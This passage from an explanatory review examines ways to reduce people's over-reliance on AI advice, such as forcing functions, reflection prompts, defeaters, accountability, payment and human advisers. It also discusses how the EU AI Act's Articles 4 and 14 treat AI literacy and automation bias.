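In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that forcing functions significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations. They also found a trade-off between how well people did with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Forcing functions may therefore give the least help to people who are disinclined to think hard, although Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that such people can benefit too.

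A later test gives some reason to think the gains from making people check can outweigh the losses. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. The accuracy result is more useful, because rejecting correct advice would have lowered accuracy.

Deciding before seeing the advice gives people something to compare it with, which is useful only if they have some idea of the answer. A person who asks whether two medicines interact may only be able to guess. Deciding first also doesn't make people keep a correct answer, as the experiments with pathologists and with Jones and colleagues' students showed.

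*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the methods that most reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. This is a bigger problem at home than at work. A hospital can require its doctors to enter a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but someone whose chatbot makes them answer their own question first can switch to another one.

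### Systems that challenge their own advice

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two designs for cases where people defer to a system despite evidence against it. The first, a reflection machine, gives the user questions to consider about a recommendation, such as whether there is another interpretation or whether the recommendation fails to account for something unusual about the patient. The second, a defeater, is a signal that the recommendation may be wrong. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the data behind the recommendation, while a rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion.

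Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that the landlord can keep the deposit. A reflection machine might ask what the contract says about damage. An undercutting defeater might be that the answer relies on another country's law, and a rebutting defeater might be a rule that entitles the tenant to the money.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue for these designs but do not test them. They cite research suggesting that prompts to reflect can strengthen critical thinking, which is weaker evidence than a trial showing that people follow wrong advice less often and still follow correct advice. They also accept that users may come to treat the questions as a formality, that too many defeaters could overload people, and that neither design suits decisions people must make in seconds.

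One objection is that a reflection machine could itself mislead people. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it asks questions instead of supplying facts, so users have less to defer to. But questions can mislead too. If the chatbot asks the tenant only about damage, the tenant may never think to ask whether the landlord protected the deposit properly.

*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related design in which several AI systems disagree openly and one acts as devil's advocate. Users would have to choose between competing arguments instead of receiving a single answer. This design has not been tested in a trial either. When the first answer is right, a fluent argument against it may persuade users to abandon it, so a fair test would have to include plenty of cases where the first answer is right.

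### Time, accountability, money and human help

Few trials have changed people's circumstances to make them check more, and of these changes, accountability has been studied the longest. Jovchevski and colleagues describe experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer omission and commission errors when they knew beforehand that they would be accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Being accountable for a different part of the task did not help.

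Kupfer and colleagues found no such benefit. One of their groups read that data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. These participants reported feeling more responsible, but they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants than the control group. People in experiments may already expect the researchers to judge them, which would weaken the effect of these instructions. The experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit because it had only about 30 people per group.

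*Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that making a check more worthwhile can reduce over-reliance. As described above, payment with feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants more selective, and payment alone partly protected Marcoccia and colleagues' participants. A chatbot company can't easily pay its users to be right, but it could tell them when an earlier answer proved wrong.

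Giving people more time is almost untested as a way to make them check. Shaw and Nave limited the time people had for puzzles, which differs from giving a tired parent a free hour to look something up. None of the trials described here gave people access to a human adviser either, though surveys suggest many people use chatbots because they can't afford or reach one.

A human adviser could avoid much of the trade-off, because a check gives people new information instead of just making them suspicious. Suppose 1,000 people receive advice from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, and 30% of them ring a free advice line whatever the chatbot told them. About 60 of those 300 callers will have received wrong advice. If the adviser recognises 90% of the errors, the calls will prevent 54 mistakes. The adviser might also cause some mistakes by rejecting correct advice, but probably far fewer than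 the 80 caused by the warning in the earlier example. These figures are invented, and a trial would have to find out how many people ring and whether those who most need to ring do so.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses both knowledge of AI and automation bias. On 24 July 2026, the EU published a regulation amending the Act (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), the revised Article 4 still requires organisations that supply or use AI systems to support AI literacy among their staff and others acting on their behalf, though they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level.

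Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and override their output. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

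Critics object that laws of this kind put the burden on the person using the AI. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation relies on human oversight without defining adequate supervision or the skills it requires. If a biased recruitment system rejects a good applicant, the company can blame the recruiter who approved the result, even if the recruiter had only two minutes and no practical way to find the error.

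The objection is only partly fair to Article 14, which places duties on the provider as well as the overseer. But making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard if it only means giving them a warning like Vicente and Matute's or a notice of legal responsibility like Kupfer and colleagues'. Requiring companies to show that their staff catch planted errors would test oversight more directly than requiring awareness.

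Articles 4 and 14 offer little help to someone at home asking a general chatbot about a rash, because Article 4 concerns people who work for an organisation and Article 14 concerns those who oversee a high-risk system. A private user has no employer to provide training and no colleague to share the checking.
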